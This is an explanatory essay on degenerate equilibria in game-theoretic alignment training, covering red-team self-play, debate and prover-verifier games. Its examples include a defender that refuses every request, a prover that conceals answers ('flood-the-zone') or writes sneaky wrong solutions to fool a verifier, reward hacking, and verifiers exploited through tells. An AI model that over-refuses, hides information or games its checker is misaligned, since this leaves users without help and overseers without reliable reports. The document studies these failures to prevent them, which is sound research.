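# Degenerate equilibria in game-theoretic alignment schemes and how to rule them out

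## Training games and what makes an equilibrium degenerate

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems do what their designers intend. Developers commonly train language models for this by scoring their answers, using either people or a second model that imitates people's ratings, and reinforcing the answers that score well. Scoring works less well when nobody can think of all the prompts that might draw out a harmful answer, or when an answer is too difficult for the scorer to check. Several research groups have therefore proposed training AI systems through games. For example, one model might search for prompts that make another fail, or one might argue for an answer while another looks for flaws in the argument. If the game works, the players' efforts to win reveal information that the designer could not collect directly.

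Whether a training game works depends on where it settles. Game theorists call such a point an equilibrium, and many games have several, some of them useless to the designer. For example, a model that refuses every request never gives a harmful answer, so no attacker can beat it, but nobody can learn from its refusals which requests were dangerous.

### Players, payoffs and equilibria

A game consists of players, the strategies available to each, and a payoff for each player that depends on what all of them do. A strategy specifies what the player does in every situation that may come up. When the player is a neural network, the strategy is the network's whole mapping from inputs to outputs, the payoff is the reward, and training pushes the network towards outputs that received more reward.

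Two drivers meet on a narrow road. Each can keep left or keep right, and each gets a payoff of 1 if they pass safely and 0 if they collide. A best response is the strategy that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the others do. If the other driver keeps right, the best response is to keep right. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing alone, so both keeping right and both keeping left are equilibria. An equilibrium can persist even when every player would prefer a different one. If everybody in a country drives on the left but would rather drive on the right, a driver who switches alone would collide with oncoming cars.

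In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is always the other's loss. For example, two people each show a coin, and one wins a penny from the other if the faces match and loses a penny if they differ. The only equilibrium is for each to show heads half the time at random, since an opponent could exploit any predictable pattern.

In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one player, the leader, commits first, anticipating the other's best response. The numbers in the following example come from *Lecture 4* of an MIT course (Wolitzky, 2024). A customer is choosing between two products. Only one is right for the customer, each is equally likely to be that one, and only the salesperson knows which it is. The salesperson earns 1 from selling product 1, 2 from selling product 2, and nothing without a sale. The customer gains 1/3 from the right product and loses 1 from the wrong one, so buys only when at least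 three-quarters sure. If the salesperson can't commit in advance, the best equilibrium earns the salesperson 1 on average, because the customer knows that a salesperson who could sell product 2 just by recommending it would always do so. If the salesperson instead commits to recommending product 2 whenever it is right and in a third of the cases where it is wrong, that recommendation is correct exactly three-quarters of the time. The customer then follows it, and the salesperson's average earnings rise to 5/3.

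### Four training games

Red-teaming means attacking one's own system to find its faults. In the game Liu, Jiang and colleagues describe in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025), an attacker rewrites a harmful or harmless seed request into a prompt, and a defender answers it. Classifiers then judge the prompt and the answer. The defender gains a fixed reward for a harmless answer and loses the same amount for a harmful one. It also gains reward for refusing harmful prompts and answering harmless ones, so it loses reward for refusing a benign request, as Jaques explains in *Multi-agent RL for Provably Robust LLM Safety* (2025). The attacker receives the opposite reward. The designer hopes to discover attacks nobody had thought of and to end up with a defender that withstands them. *GPT-Red* (2026) scales up the game by training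 one attacker together with a varied collection of defenders. The rewards need not sum to zero, and *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) defines a separate one for each side.

Debate is a game for questions whose answers a person cannot check unaided. In *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), two models each state an answer and then take turns making short statements, after which a human judge picks the winner. Each debater's payoff is its probability of winning, which makes the game zero-sum. For example, when asked where to go on holiday, one debater says Alaska and the other says Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, the second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks, and so on until one of them has no answer. The judge sees only one path through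 an enormous tree of possible arguments, but when both debaters are strong, that path is evidence about the whole tree. The designer hopes to learn the true answer, which depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues treat that assumption as an empirical matter, and it is most doubtful when arguments are too long for anyone to find the flaw.

*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang et al., 2021) introduces the prover-verifier game. A weak but trusted verifier must answer a yes-or-no question, and a capable but untrusted prover sends it a message. The verifier's reward rises with the probability it puts on the correct answer, while the prover's rises with the probability the verifier puts on "yes", whether or not that is correct. Their interests therefore align when the correct answer is yes and conflict when it is no. In one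 of the paper's tasks, the verifier must decide whether an image contains a blue plus sign. The prover sends coordinates and the verifier looks there. If the image has no blue plus, the prover can only point to the patch that looks most like one. The designer wants a checking procedure that is complete (some prover can get every correct answer accepted) and sound (no prover can get an incorrect answer accepted). Some versions of the game also have equilibria in which the verifier ignores the prover or the prover reveals nothing.

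In self-play, a model trains with itself or a copy of itself as its opponent or partner. Any of these games can use self-play. Liu and colleagues have one network play both attacker and defender under different instructions and learn from the payoffs of both roles. In other versions, one copy is rewarded for setting tasks well and another for solving them. The designer hopes the opponent or teacher will improve along with the learner, as it did when AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at Go by playing itself.

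### When an equilibrium is degenerate

An equilibrium is degenerate if some player's behaviour does not depend on the information the game was built to draw out. In an informative equilibrium, play reveals that information to the designer or judge. The clearest sign of degeneracy is a null strategy, which ignores its input, for example by always refusing or always answering "yes".

To apply the definition, we first have to identify the relevant information in each game. In debate, it is which answer is true. In the prover-verifier game, it is whether the correct answer is yes. In the red-team game, it is which prompts are harmful and which of those get through. A defender that refuses everything responds the same way to a request for bomb instructions as to a request for a bread recipe. The same game can have both degenerate and non-degenerate equilibria. *The Attacker in the Mirror* (La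 Malfa, La Malfa et al., 2026) proves this for red-teaming, where a defender that always refuses and one that is safe and fully helpful can both occur in equilibrium.

Reward hacking is a different problem from a degenerate equilibrium. A model hacks its reward when it gets a high score for something the designer did not want, for instance because the scorer mistakes a confident tone for a correct answer. Better scoring fixes this, which is partly why Paulus and colleagues have their judge compare pairs of answers instead of grading each one separately. A degenerate equilibrium can arise even when every payoff is exactly what the designer intended. For example, two players who would both earn more by sharing information can settle on sharing none.

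Training can also fail to reach an equilibrium. Irving and colleagues worried that debaters might learn to be honest, forget how to defend against dishonesty, and then lose when dishonest play reappears by chance. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) describes a less visible failure in GRPO, a training method that grades each output against the average of a group. Suppose one network plays both sides of a zero-sum game, and the same output enters the group twice, with reward *r* in one role and −*r* in the other. The two contributions cancel exactly, so the game gives the network no training signal. Training then looks settled even though a player might gain by changing strategy. Using separate copies of the network, or separate groups for the two roles, avoids this. To tell such a stall from an equilibrium, one can freeze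 every player but one and train that one further. At an equilibrium it gains nothing, though a failure to gain proves little if the extra training was weak.

Finally, an equilibrium may be informative but serve the wrong goal. Liu and colleagues prove that at a Nash equilibrium of the zero-sum red-team game, the defender answers every prompt safely, as judged by a reward model. If the reward model passes some class of harmful answers, the equilibrium defender may well give them. It would still tailor its answers to each prompt, and the designer could learn a lot from it. Reward hacking and a badly chosen goal can both lead to this outcome, and in either case the fix is to change what the payoffs measure.

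### Babbling

The oldest well-studied degenerate equilibrium comes from the economic theory of cheap talk, in which messages affect payoffs only through what the listener does next. The standard model, from Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), has an informed sender and a receiver who acts.

*Effective Communication in Cheap-Talk Games* (Gordon, Kartik and colleagues, 2022) works through the smallest example. The state is low or high with equal probability. The sender sees the state and sends the message "low" or "high". The receiver sees only the message and takes a low or a high action. Both get 2 if the action matches the state and 0 if it does not. Since their payoffs are always equal, each cell has one number, the average payoff to each player.

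| Sender | Receiver always acts high | Receiver follows the message | Receiver reverses the message | Receiver always acts low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always says "high" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Honest | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Reverses the truth | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Always says "low" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the top left corner, the sender says "high" in either state and the receiver acts high on either message, so they match half the time. If the sender alone becomes honest, the receiver still acts high, so the payoff stays at 1, as it does throughout the first column. If the receiver alone starts following the message, the message is still always "high", so the payoff stays at 1, as it does throughout the first row. Neither gains by changing alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium, even though both would get 2 if they made both changes. Economists call this a babbling equilibrium, and every cheap-talk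 game has one. In Wolitzky's definition, the sender sends each message with the same probability in every state, and the receiver does whatever is best given prior beliefs.

Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, give a version with unequal stakes. A firm must give Sally a demanding or an undemanding job, knowing only that her ability is equally likely to be high or low. If her ability is high, the demanding job gives her 2 and the firm 1. If it is low, the undemanding job gives her 1 and the firm 3. A mismatch gives both nothing. If the firm ignores what she says, its best choice is always the undemanding job, which gives the firm an average of 1.5 and Sally 0.5. If she is honest and the firm listens, the firm averages 2 and Sally 1.5. Ignoring her can still be an equilibrium, because Sally then gains nothing by being honest, and the firm has no reason to listen if what she says is unrelated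 to her ability.

Farrell and Rabin consider this equilibrium absurd for people who share a language, because people start from the usual meaning of words and then ask whether the speaker has a reason to lie. Language models also begin their training games with a human language, which probably gives them some protection that two networks starting from random weights lack.

The problem is harder when the sender's and receiver's interests diverge. In the standard numerical case, the state is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The receiver wants an action equal to the state, the sender wants one that is higher by a bias *b*, and each loses the square of the action's distance from its ideal. Crawford and Sobel showed that in equilibrium the sender in effect reports only which of several intervals contains the state. In the babbling equilibrium there is only one interval, so the receiver always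 picks 1/2 and loses 1/12 on average, about 0.083. With *b* = 0.1 there is one other equilibrium, with two intervals that meet at 0.3. (A sender who sees exactly 0.3 wants an action of 0.4, halfway between the receiver's two actions, 0.15 and 0.65, and so is indifferent between the two messages.) This equilibrium lowers the receiver's average loss to about 0.031 and the sender's from 0.093 to 0.041. Once *b* reaches 1/4, babbling is the only equilibrium.

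Wolitzky notes that if players' interests are wholly opposed, every equilibrium gives the same payoffs as babbling. This is a good reason for debate to set the debaters against each other and not against the judge, and for the prover's interests to align with the verifier's on half the questions.

Babbling is also hard to recognise from outside. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) tests language models as senders in this game and compares them with the most informative equilibrium. A model that conveys less than it would in that equilibrium may be playing a less informative one, or it may be failing to communicate.

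### Three ways to rule out a bad equilibrium

A designer can change the payoffs or rules so that the bad outcome is no longer an equilibrium, adopt a stricter solution concept that excludes it, or keep training from reaching it.

The most direct way to rule out a degenerate equilibrium is to change the payoffs. In *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026), the defender earns a helpfulness reward on benign requests, expressly to prevent a "degenerate refuse-everything strategy". In cheap talk, the corresponding change is to penalise misreporting, and the penalty can be tiny. *Private Languages* (2026) analyses a sender who is penalised for departing from a reference report. It finds that, under a stability condition, reports become fully revealing as the penalty shrinks towards zero, although babbling is again an equilibrium when the penalty is exactly zero. The rules of the game matter too.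 Anil and colleagues show that the equilibria of the prover-verifier game depend on which player commits first.

Adding a second sender creates good equilibria but removes none of the bad ones. Wolitzky describes equilibria in which the receiver answers any disagreement with an action that both senders dislike, and both tell the truth. But *A Case for Competition in Information Provision* (2026) points out that one sender can always babble while the receiver ignores him, so the game plays out as it would with a single sender. Debate avoids this problem so long as the judge is a person who follows an instruction to weigh what both sides say, and so is not free to ignore either side.

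A solution concept is a rule for which outcomes count as equilibria, and a refinement is a stricter rule that admits fewer. *MAGIC* (2026) replaces Nash equilibrium in the red-team game with subgame perfection, under which the defender must give a best response to every possible prompt, including those the attacker is not expected to send. Refusing everything can be a best response to an attacker who sends only harmful prompts, but it is not subgame perfect if a helpful answer to a harmless prompt earns a higher reward than a refusal.

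The usual refinements do not rule out babbling in cheap-talk games, as *Persuasive Selection in Signaling Games* (Zeng, 2025) explains. They restrict what a receiver may believe after an unexpected message, but a babbling sender can use every message at random, so no message is unexpected. A refinement can also exclude too much. Neologism-proofness, proposed by the economist Joseph Farrell, rejects an equilibrium if some type of sender could credibly announce itself. In one of Zeng's examples, type 1 gets 2 if the receiver identifies it and 0 if the receiver cannot tell the types apart. Type 2 gets 2 if the receiver cannot tell them apart, 1 if it passes for type 1, and 0 if it is identified. Type 1's announcement seems credible because type 2 does better under babbling than by imitating it, so babbling fails the test. But once type 1 announces itself, the receiver can identify type 2 by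 its silence, so type 2 now prefers to imitate type 1. Because babbling is the game's only equilibrium, the refinement leaves the game with no equilibrium.

Narrower criteria do better. Chen, Kartik and Sobel (2008), in *Selecting Cheap-Talk Equilibria*, reject an equilibrium if the lowest type of sender would rather reveal itself. With a bias of 0.1, a sender at state 0 wants an action of 0.1. Babbling gives it 0.5 and revealing itself would give it 0, which is closer, so babbling fails. The two-interval equilibrium gives it 0.15, which is closer still, so that equilibrium passes. Gordon and colleagues instead allow only strategies in which the sender never sends a lower message in a higher state and the receiver never takes a lower action after a higher message. This removes the two "reverses" strategies from the table above. Honesty then does at least as well as always saying "high" against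 every remaining receiver strategy, and better against one, so the restriction and a dominance argument together select the informative equilibrium, though neither is enough alone.

Refinements are of limited use in AI training because learning algorithms do not enforce them. Subgame perfection may require a defender to give a best response to every prompt, but training rewards the defender only on the prompts that occur. Unless the designer ensures that harmless prompts occur, as Liu and colleagues do with their benign seeds, training does not push the network toward the behavior that subgame perfection requires. Where babbling is the only equilibrium, as with a bias above 1/4, there is no better equilibrium to select, so the payoffs or the rules have to change.

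The path of training can also determine which equilibrium the players reach. Gordon and colleagues prove that players who keep switching to best responses end up at the most informative equilibrium, provided they keep to ordered strategies and the game meets a regularity condition. When the condition fails, the end point can depend on the starting point. Designers of AI games have some control over that starting point. *GPT-Red* begins with attacker and defender models that already reason well, and *Learning to Attack and Defend* trains its attacker alone before the two learn together. Many schemes also use anchoring, a penalty for moving far from a fixed reference model, which both changes the payoffs and keeps training near its starting point. A good starting point alone doesn't remove the bad equilibrium from the game, so a longer run or a different random seed may still lead to it.

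## Verifiers that ignore the prover, and provers that reveal nothing

In a babbling equilibrium, the sender reveals nothing and the receiver ignores the messages. In the prover-verifier game, either problem can occur without the other. Whether one occurs, and which, depends on the order in which the players choose their strategies and on when they learn the question. Anil and colleagues checked all the possible orders and found two in which every equilibrium is complete and sound.

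### Two losses and eight orders of play

Each question *x* has a correct answer *y*, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The prover sees *x* and sends a message *z*, and the verifier then assigns a probability *p* to each answer. The players try to minimise these losses:

- Verifier's loss = average of −log *p*(*y* | *x*, *z*)
- Prover's loss = average of −log *p*(1 | *x*, *z*)

For a probability *p*, −log *p* is 0 when *p* is 1 and grows without limit as *p* approaches 0. With natural logarithms, it is 0.01 when *p* is 0.99, 0.69 when *p* is 0.5, and 4.61 when *p* is 0.01.

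For a neural network, choosing a strategy means fixing the weights. The two players can choose simultaneously or in either order. If they choose in turn, the second knows the first's weights, and the first takes this into account when choosing, as in a Stackelberg equilibrium. An instance, meaning a question and its correct answer, can arrive before, between or after the players' choices, which gives eight possible orders in total.

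| Order | Is every equilibrium complete and sound? | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier, prover, instance | Yes | Nothing |
| Verifier, instance, prover | Yes | Nothing |
| Both players at once, instance | No | Coordination problem |
| Prover, verifier, instance | No | Flood-the-zone |
| Prover, instance, verifier | No | Trivial verifier |
| Instance, both players at once | No | Trivial verifier |
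| Instance, verifier, prover | No | Trivial verifier |
| Instance, prover, verifier | No | Trivial verifier |

In half of these orders, the verifier sees the instance before it fixes its weights. It can then achieve zero loss by choosing weights that give the right answer to that instance whatever the prover sends. Anil and colleagues call this the trivial verifier. For example, if an image contains a blue plus sign, a verifier that always says "yes" is right about that image but is no use for judging other images. The closest equivalent in ordinary training is a verifier that memorises the answers to its training questions and so doesn't need the prover. Designers can guard against that by supplying new questions throughout training.

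### When the prover commits first

The other failures are easiest to see in a very small game, which Anil and colleagues call the binary erasure channel. The answer is yes for half the questions and no for the other half, and the verifier sees only the prover's message. The prover can always send a blank, but it can send "1" only when the answer is yes and "0" only when it is no, so a "1" proves that the answer is yes.

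Suppose the prover commits first to revealing the answer every time. The verifier's best response is to believe it. Suppose the verifier's probability of "yes" is 0.99 after a "1" and 0.01 after a "0", since a probability of zero would make the prover's loss infinite. The prover then loses 0.01 on half the questions and 4.61 on the other half, an average of about 2.3. If it instead commits to sending a blank every time, the verifier can do no better than a probability of 0.5, and the prover's loss falls to log 2, or about 0.69, so it conceals the answer. Anil and colleagues call this flood-the-zone, after the propaganda tactic of spreading so much misinformation that people cannot tell what is true.

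Partial honesty does not help the prover either. Suppose it sends the proof on half of the yes questions and a blank on everything else. Each proof removes a yes question from the blanks, so a blank now comes from a yes question only a third of the time, and the verifier lowers its probability of yes to match. Even with no penalty for sending proofs, the prover's average loss is three-quarters of log 3, or 0.82.

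The same thing happens however the prover mixes its messages. The verifier's best response is always to report the true probability of yes given the message, and these probabilities average out to one half whatever the prover does. Because −log *p* is convex (it rises more steeply as *p* falls), the prover loses more from the low probabilities than it gains from the high ones, so it does best when every message leads to the same probability. The salesperson in the earlier example did gain by revealing something, because the customer's decision was all or nothing and a recommendation only had to make the customer three-quarters sure. Flood-the-zone therefore needs a prover that commits first, a verifier that answers with an honest probability, and a convex loss for the prover. If the prover's loss fell linearly as the probability rose, its average loss would be the same whatever it revealed.

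### When the verifier commits first

If the verifier instead commits first, it again gives "yes" a probability of 0.99 after a "1" and 0.01 after a "0", but it must also decide in advance how to treat a blank.

| Probability of "yes" after a blank | Prover's best response | Prover's loss | Verifier's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Proof if yes, either message if no | 2.31 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | Proof if yes, blank if no | 0.35 | 0.35 |
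| 0.99 | Either message if yes, blank if no | 0.01 | 2.31 |

The verifier does best by treating a blank as a sign that the answer is no. The prover would still prefer to conceal everything for a loss of only 0.69, but that worked only because the verifier adjusted to it. If the verifier doesn't adjust, the prover's loss on a yes question is 4.61 for a blank and 0.01 for a proof, so it sends the proof.

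Anil and colleagues prove the general result for any yes-or-no problem in which the verifier has a complete and sound policy available. If the verifier commits to that policy, its loss is zero, because the prover's best response is to prove every true claim and no message can get a false claim accepted. Any other policy gives the verifier a positive loss. An incomplete policy rejects some true claim whatever the prover sends. An unsound policy accepts some message in support of a false claim, and the prover, choosing second, will send that message. Neither kind of policy can be part of an equilibrium, since the verifier could avoid the loss by switching to a complete and sound one. The result holds whether the prover fixes its weights before the question arrives or tailors its message to each question.

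This depends on the verifier's probabilities staying above zero. If the verifier gives false claims a probability of exactly zero, the prover's average loss is infinite whatever it does on the other questions, so a prover that fixes its weights in advance cannot lower that loss by proving the true claims.

When both players choose at the same time, the good outcome is still an equilibrium. If the verifier accepts only proofs, the prover can do no better than to supply them, and if the prover supplies them, the verifier has no reason to change. But there is also an equilibrium in which the prover always sends a blank and the verifier answers 0.5 to every message. Neither player can solve this coordination problem alone, because the verifier would still answer 0.5 if the prover started sending proofs, and no proofs would arrive if the verifier started trusting them.

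This equilibrium is like babbling in cheap talk, with one difference. In cheap talk, a message means only what the players' strategies make it mean, but here the prover can send a "1" only when the answer to the question is yes. The verifier loses nothing by ignoring proofs, but only because it never receives any. A solution concept that required sensible responses to unexpected messages would therefore rule out this equilibrium, although such refinements fail to rule out babbling in cheap talk. This helps less in a realistic game, where the verifier has to learn what a proof looks like and cannot learn it from a prover that never sends one.

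### What gradient descent does

For the erasure channel, Anil and colleagues also prove where gradient descent ends up, and the answer again depends on who anticipates whom.

The first case is simultaneous play with a verifier that learns much faster than the prover, so its probabilities always match the prover's current behaviour. Suppose the prover starts by sending the proof on half of the yes questions, admitting the truth on half of the no questions, and sending a blank otherwise. The verifier then gives "yes" a probability of 0.5 after a blank. The prover does better with a proof on yes questions and with a blank on no questions, so training makes it prove more true claims and admit fewer false ones. By the time it proves 90 per cent of the true claims and admits only 10 per cent of the false ones, a blank earns a probability of about 0.1. Once it proves every true claim, a blank earns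 no more than an admission. The verifier now accepts only proofs, and the players have reached the good equilibrium.

The theorem requires every permitted message to have nonzero probability at the start. This avoids the coordination problem because the verifier always sees some proofs and can learn to trust them. The theorem also requires entropy regularisation, which penalises the verifier for extreme probabilities. In this game, that is equivalent to label smoothing, or training the verifier towards targets such as 0.99 and 0.01 instead of 1 and 0. With a penalty of strength λ, the verifier's lowest probability is λ/(1 + 2λ), so a λ of about 0.01 gives the 0.01 used above. Without the penalty, the verifier's probability after an admission would reach zero and the prover's loss would become infinite. The drawback is that the final verifier still gives every false claim a small probability.

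If the prover leads, gradient descent moves it in the opposite direction. The messages, losses and starting point are the same, but the prover's gradient now includes the effect of its behaviour on the verifier's probabilities. At the starting point above, the slope of the prover's loss with respect to how often it proves true claims changes from −0.68 to +0.30, so proving more claims now raises its loss instead of lowering it. In general, the slope changes from −log(1 + *u*) to *u* − log(1 + *u*) for some positive *u*, and the second expression is always positive. At any learning rate, the prover ends up sending a blank on every question.

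The two results differ because the prover takes the verifier's learning into account in only one of them. The message order is the same in both, with the prover sending its message before the verifier answers. This suggests that a more capable prover, if it could predict how its behaviour would change the verifier, might start to conceal information even in a training run that its designers had set up as simultaneous play.

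Anil and colleagues show only local convergence for a verifier that leads, meaning gradient descent reaches the good equilibrium if it starts close enough to it.

### Solutions written by language models

In these games the verifier answers the question itself, but developers of language models often need a verifier that judges a written solution. *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen et al., 2024) adapts the game for this purpose. One prover plays two roles. In the helpful role it earns reward for correct solutions, and in the sneaky role for incorrect ones. A solution that fits the role earns more when the verifier scores it higher, and always earns more than one that does not fit. The verifier sees both kinds of solution in equal proportion and is penalized for scoring them wrongly.

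Their Theorem 1 assumes that the prover can be any deterministic mapping from problems to solutions. Under that assumption, a verifier-first equilibrium is equivalent to completeness and soundness, meaning that the helpful prover solves every problem, the verifier fully accepts its solutions, and every incorrect solution gets a score of zero. If the verifier gave some incorrect solution a positive score, the sneaky prover could earn more by switching to that solution on that one problem and keeping all its others, so this would not be an equilibrium. The proof also assumes that the verifier can reach a loss of zero.

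A language model can't change its solution to one problem and keep all the others, because they all depend on the same weights. A version of the model that exploits a flaw in the verifier on one rare problem may do worse elsewhere and earn less overall. If so, the prover's best available response doesn't exploit the flaw, and the flaw doesn't reduce the verifier's payoff. Equilibrium then guarantees only that the verifier handles the solutions the prover actually writes.

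Kirchner and colleagues say that their practice does not match the theorem and that they look for an approximate local equilibrium instead. In each round they train the verifier on solutions from earlier provers and then train the prover against the fixed verifier, so the verifier reacts to past provers rather than anticipating the next one. In their experiments, a reward that breaks the theorem's conditions also worked better than one that meets them.

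### Verifiers that are allowed to make mistakes

Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, question the requirement in Anil and colleagues' theorem for a deterministic policy that never accepts a false claim. Complexity theorists usually require less. They define the completeness error as the largest chance that the verifier rejects a true claim from an honest prover, and the soundness error as the largest chance that any prover gets a false claim accepted. In Hammond and Adam-Day's definition, a protocol is valid if these two errors add up to less than 1.

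Repetition strengthens that standard. Suppose true claims always pass and false ones pass half the time. If the verifier repeats the exchange ten times with fresh random choices and accepts only if all ten succeed, a false claim gets through about once in a thousand attempts. Tolerating errors also lets the verifier handle harder problems. A verifier that never accepts a false claim can check only problems in NP, whose yes answers have short proofs that are quick to check. If it accepts some risk of error and asks several rounds of questions, it can check everything in PSPACE, the problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and any amount of time.

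Hammond and Adam-Day prove that Anil and colleagues' result fails once the verifier can randomise and make mistakes. In at least one such game, a valid protocol exists, but being a verifier-first equilibrium is neither necessary nor sufficient for a protocol to be valid. Averaging the losses can cause this kind of failure because soundness has to hold on every question, while a verifier can lower its average loss by doing badly on a rare question in order to do well on a common one.

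They therefore replace the averages with worst cases and let the two sides exchange several messages:

- Verifier's loss = worst error on true claims + worst error on false claims
- Prover's loss = worst error on true claims − worst error on false claims

In this game, a protocol is valid exactly when it is an approximate verifier-first equilibrium. The approximation is loose, because the proof sets the tolerance so that any total error below 1 qualifies. The designer would still need to repeat the protocol to make the verifier reliable.

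The worst case is also hard to measure, since a finite set of training questions may not contain it. Hammond and Adam-Day suggest adding a third player, an adversary that searches for the true claim and the false claim on which the verifier does worst. They prove that this addition leaves the verifier's and prover's equilibrium strategies unchanged. However, the adversary must be able to produce any question, and someone has to know the right answers to the questions it picks.

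In one of their experiments, the verifier had to decide whether a Python program met its specification. The provers were copies of GPT-4o and the verifiers copies of the smaller GPT-4o-mini. For each problem, the dataset contained one correct program and one with a subtle bug. Every protocol did modestly better than a verifier trained alone, and the multi-round protocol, with one prover or two, gained the most, at around 11 per cent. In a simpler task, deciding whether two graphs have the same structure, the multi-round verifier became nearly perfect on valid instances, while the verifier in Anil and colleagues' one-message game did not improve. A good strategy for that task is to pick a point in one graph and ask the prover for its counterpart in the other, which requires a verifier that can send messages.

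The programming experiment also pushed some verifiers towards a null strategy, for a reason unrelated to the order of play. Hammond and Adam-Day trained the models by expert iteration, repeatedly fine-tuning each model on its own successful attempts. They kept only exchanges in which the verifier had guessed correctly. A verifier that started out rejecting most programs therefore trained mostly on correct rejections, and went on to reject even more. This happened to both the verifier trained alone and the judge in debate. Replacing the verifier's guess with the true answer in some of the exchanges greatly reduced the drift and improved the worst-case performance of every protocol.

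### Paying the provers

A verifier can also commit first by publishing a payment rule. In *Non-Cooperative Rational Interactive Proofs*, Chen, McCauley and Singh (2019) describe a scheme in which the verifier is a fixed program that announces its procedure and payments in advance. Because the verifier isn't trained, it cannot learn to ignore the provers. The designer must choose payments that make the provers' best strategies lead to the correct answer.

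Their simplest protocol uses two provers that cannot communicate with each other. Prover 1 says whether a claim is true. If it says "false", the verifier accepts this answer and gives each prover a reward of 1/2. If it says "true", the verifier cross-examines both provers, then gives each of them 1 if they pass and −1 if they fail. Suppose honest provers always pass when the claim is true, and no provers pass more than a third of the time when it is false. If the claim is true, honest provers get 1 each, more than the 1/2 they would get if Prover 1 said "false". If the claim is false, saying "true" gets each prover at most −1/3 on average, so they do better if Prover 1 says "false".

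A bad Nash equilibrium remains. Suppose the claim is true, but both provers plan to send blank replies if the verifier cross-examines them. Prover 1 then does best to say "false", and each prover gets 1/2. Neither prover gains by becoming honest alone. If prover 1 did, prover 2's blank replies would make them both fail, and if prover 2 did, nothing would change because the cross-examination never takes place. The coordination problem is now between the two provers instead of between the prover and the verifier.

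Chen and colleagues exclude such outcomes with a stricter solution concept, the dominant strong sequential equilibrium. Like subgame perfection, it requires a best response even at points that play never reaches, and that response must be best whatever the prover believes about how play got there. Among the equilibria that meet this requirement, it selects one that gives every prover at least as high a payoff as any other, comparing them first in the smallest self-contained parts of the game and then working up to the whole. The blank-reply equilibrium fails this comparison because it gives each prover 1/2, while honesty would give each of them 1. Chen and colleagues add the comparison because provers cannot escape a bad equilibrium by changing their strategies one at a time.

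Training doesn't enforce this refinement, just as it doesn't enforce the others. The payments make honesty the best outcome for everyone, but the designer still has to get the provers to reach that outcome.

The size of the payments also matters. In a larger protocol, one prover answers a list of subquestions, and the verifier picks one answer at random to check with two other provers. If there are 100 subquestions, a single wrong answer lowers the first prover's average payment by only about 0.01. Chen and colleagues measure this loss, which they call the utility gap, because real provers may not care about very small losses. If the prover is a neural network, ordinary random variation in the reward could easily hide a difference of 0.01.

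### What training runs actually do

Verifier-first commitment has the strongest theory behind it, but Anil and colleagues did not train that way. A verifier that commits first must account for how changes to its weights will shift the prover's best response. Calculating this exactly requires inverting a matrix of second derivatives with a row and column for every prover weight, which Hammond and Adam-Day describe as intractable for large provers. Approximations that need less computation exist, but one of the best known may fail to converge. Hammond and Adam-Day acknowledge that their experiments left out some of the more advanced methods their theory calls for.

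Anil and colleagues looked for Nash equilibria instead. Every verifier-first equilibrium of their game is also a Nash equilibrium, so they propose finding a Nash equilibrium, then freezing the verifier and training the prover further against it to check whether the equilibrium is of the right kind. This check can expose a bad result but does not steer training towards a good one. The theorem that rules out the coordination problem covers verifier-first play, but they ran the simultaneous game, in which that problem can occur.

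Designers can approximate verifier-first play by letting the prover learn faster, so that it stays close to its best response as the verifier changes. But the convergence theorem for simultaneous play requires the verifier to learn faster. On the erasure channel, Anil and colleagues updated the verifier five times for every prover update, and they report that extra verifier updates help keep the verifier from ignoring the prover early in training. On the task of finding a blue plus sign, they started with one update each, then gave the prover more updates, up to 15 at a time, whenever the verifier's accuracy stayed above 75 per cent for 20 steps. They found that extra prover updates late in training helped a nearly robust verifier become fully robust sooner. A faster verifier thus seems to help the players start communicating, and a faster prover to help remove the remaining errors, but no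 theorem covers the switch from one to the other.

They also trained the prover to answer the questions itself before the game began, so that its first messages would be related to the correct answer and the verifier would have a reason to read them. Too much of this training made the results worse.

The convergence theorem for simultaneous play is the closest thing to a guarantee for this kind of training, but it applies only to the erasure channel, where the rules prevent the prover from forging a proof. A language model prover can write almost anything in support of a false claim, so the verifier has to learn what counts as a proof while the prover learns to imitate one.

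## Provers recognised by their style instead of their proof

A verifier can distinguish true claims from false ones without checking them if the prover argues for the two in different ways. Suppose a prover happens to begin arguments for true claims with "First" and arguments for false claims with "Clearly". A verifier that reads only the first word will be right every time, as long as the habit lasts. Anil and colleagues call such a habit a tell, after the poker term for a mannerism that reveals a player's hand.

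If both players are rewarded when the verifier is right, neither has a reason to stop using the tell, so relying on it is an equilibrium. The equilibrium is degenerate because the verifier's answer does not depend on whether the proof is valid. If a prover gets more reward when the verifier accepts a false claim, it should begin its false arguments with "First" too, and the tell stops working. So a tell lasts only if no prover gains by copying it, or if training never leads a prover to copy it.

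### Freezing the verifier

A verifier can reach high accuracy in training either by checking proofs or by spotting a habit that gives away the prover's false claims. To find out which it is doing, Anil and colleagues freeze the verifier and attack it. In one attack, they keep training the prover to get a "yes" on every question. In the other, they drop the prover and use a powerful optimiser to adjust the numbers that make up the message directly. Neither attack rewards keeping a habit that helps the verifier spot false claims.

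They attacked verifiers trained in the prover-verifier game and verifiers trained with a cooperative prover, which was rewarded whenever the verifier answered correctly. The tasks were the erasure channel, now with 16 possible messages, and the search for a blue plus sign. Every verifier still accepted all the true claims. The table gives the verifiers' reported precision.

| Verifier trained with | Attack | Erasure channel | Blue plus sign |
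|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative prover | Retrained prover | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Cooperative prover | Optimised messages | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Prover in the game | Retrained prover | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Prover in the game | Optimised messages | 1.0 | 0.99 |

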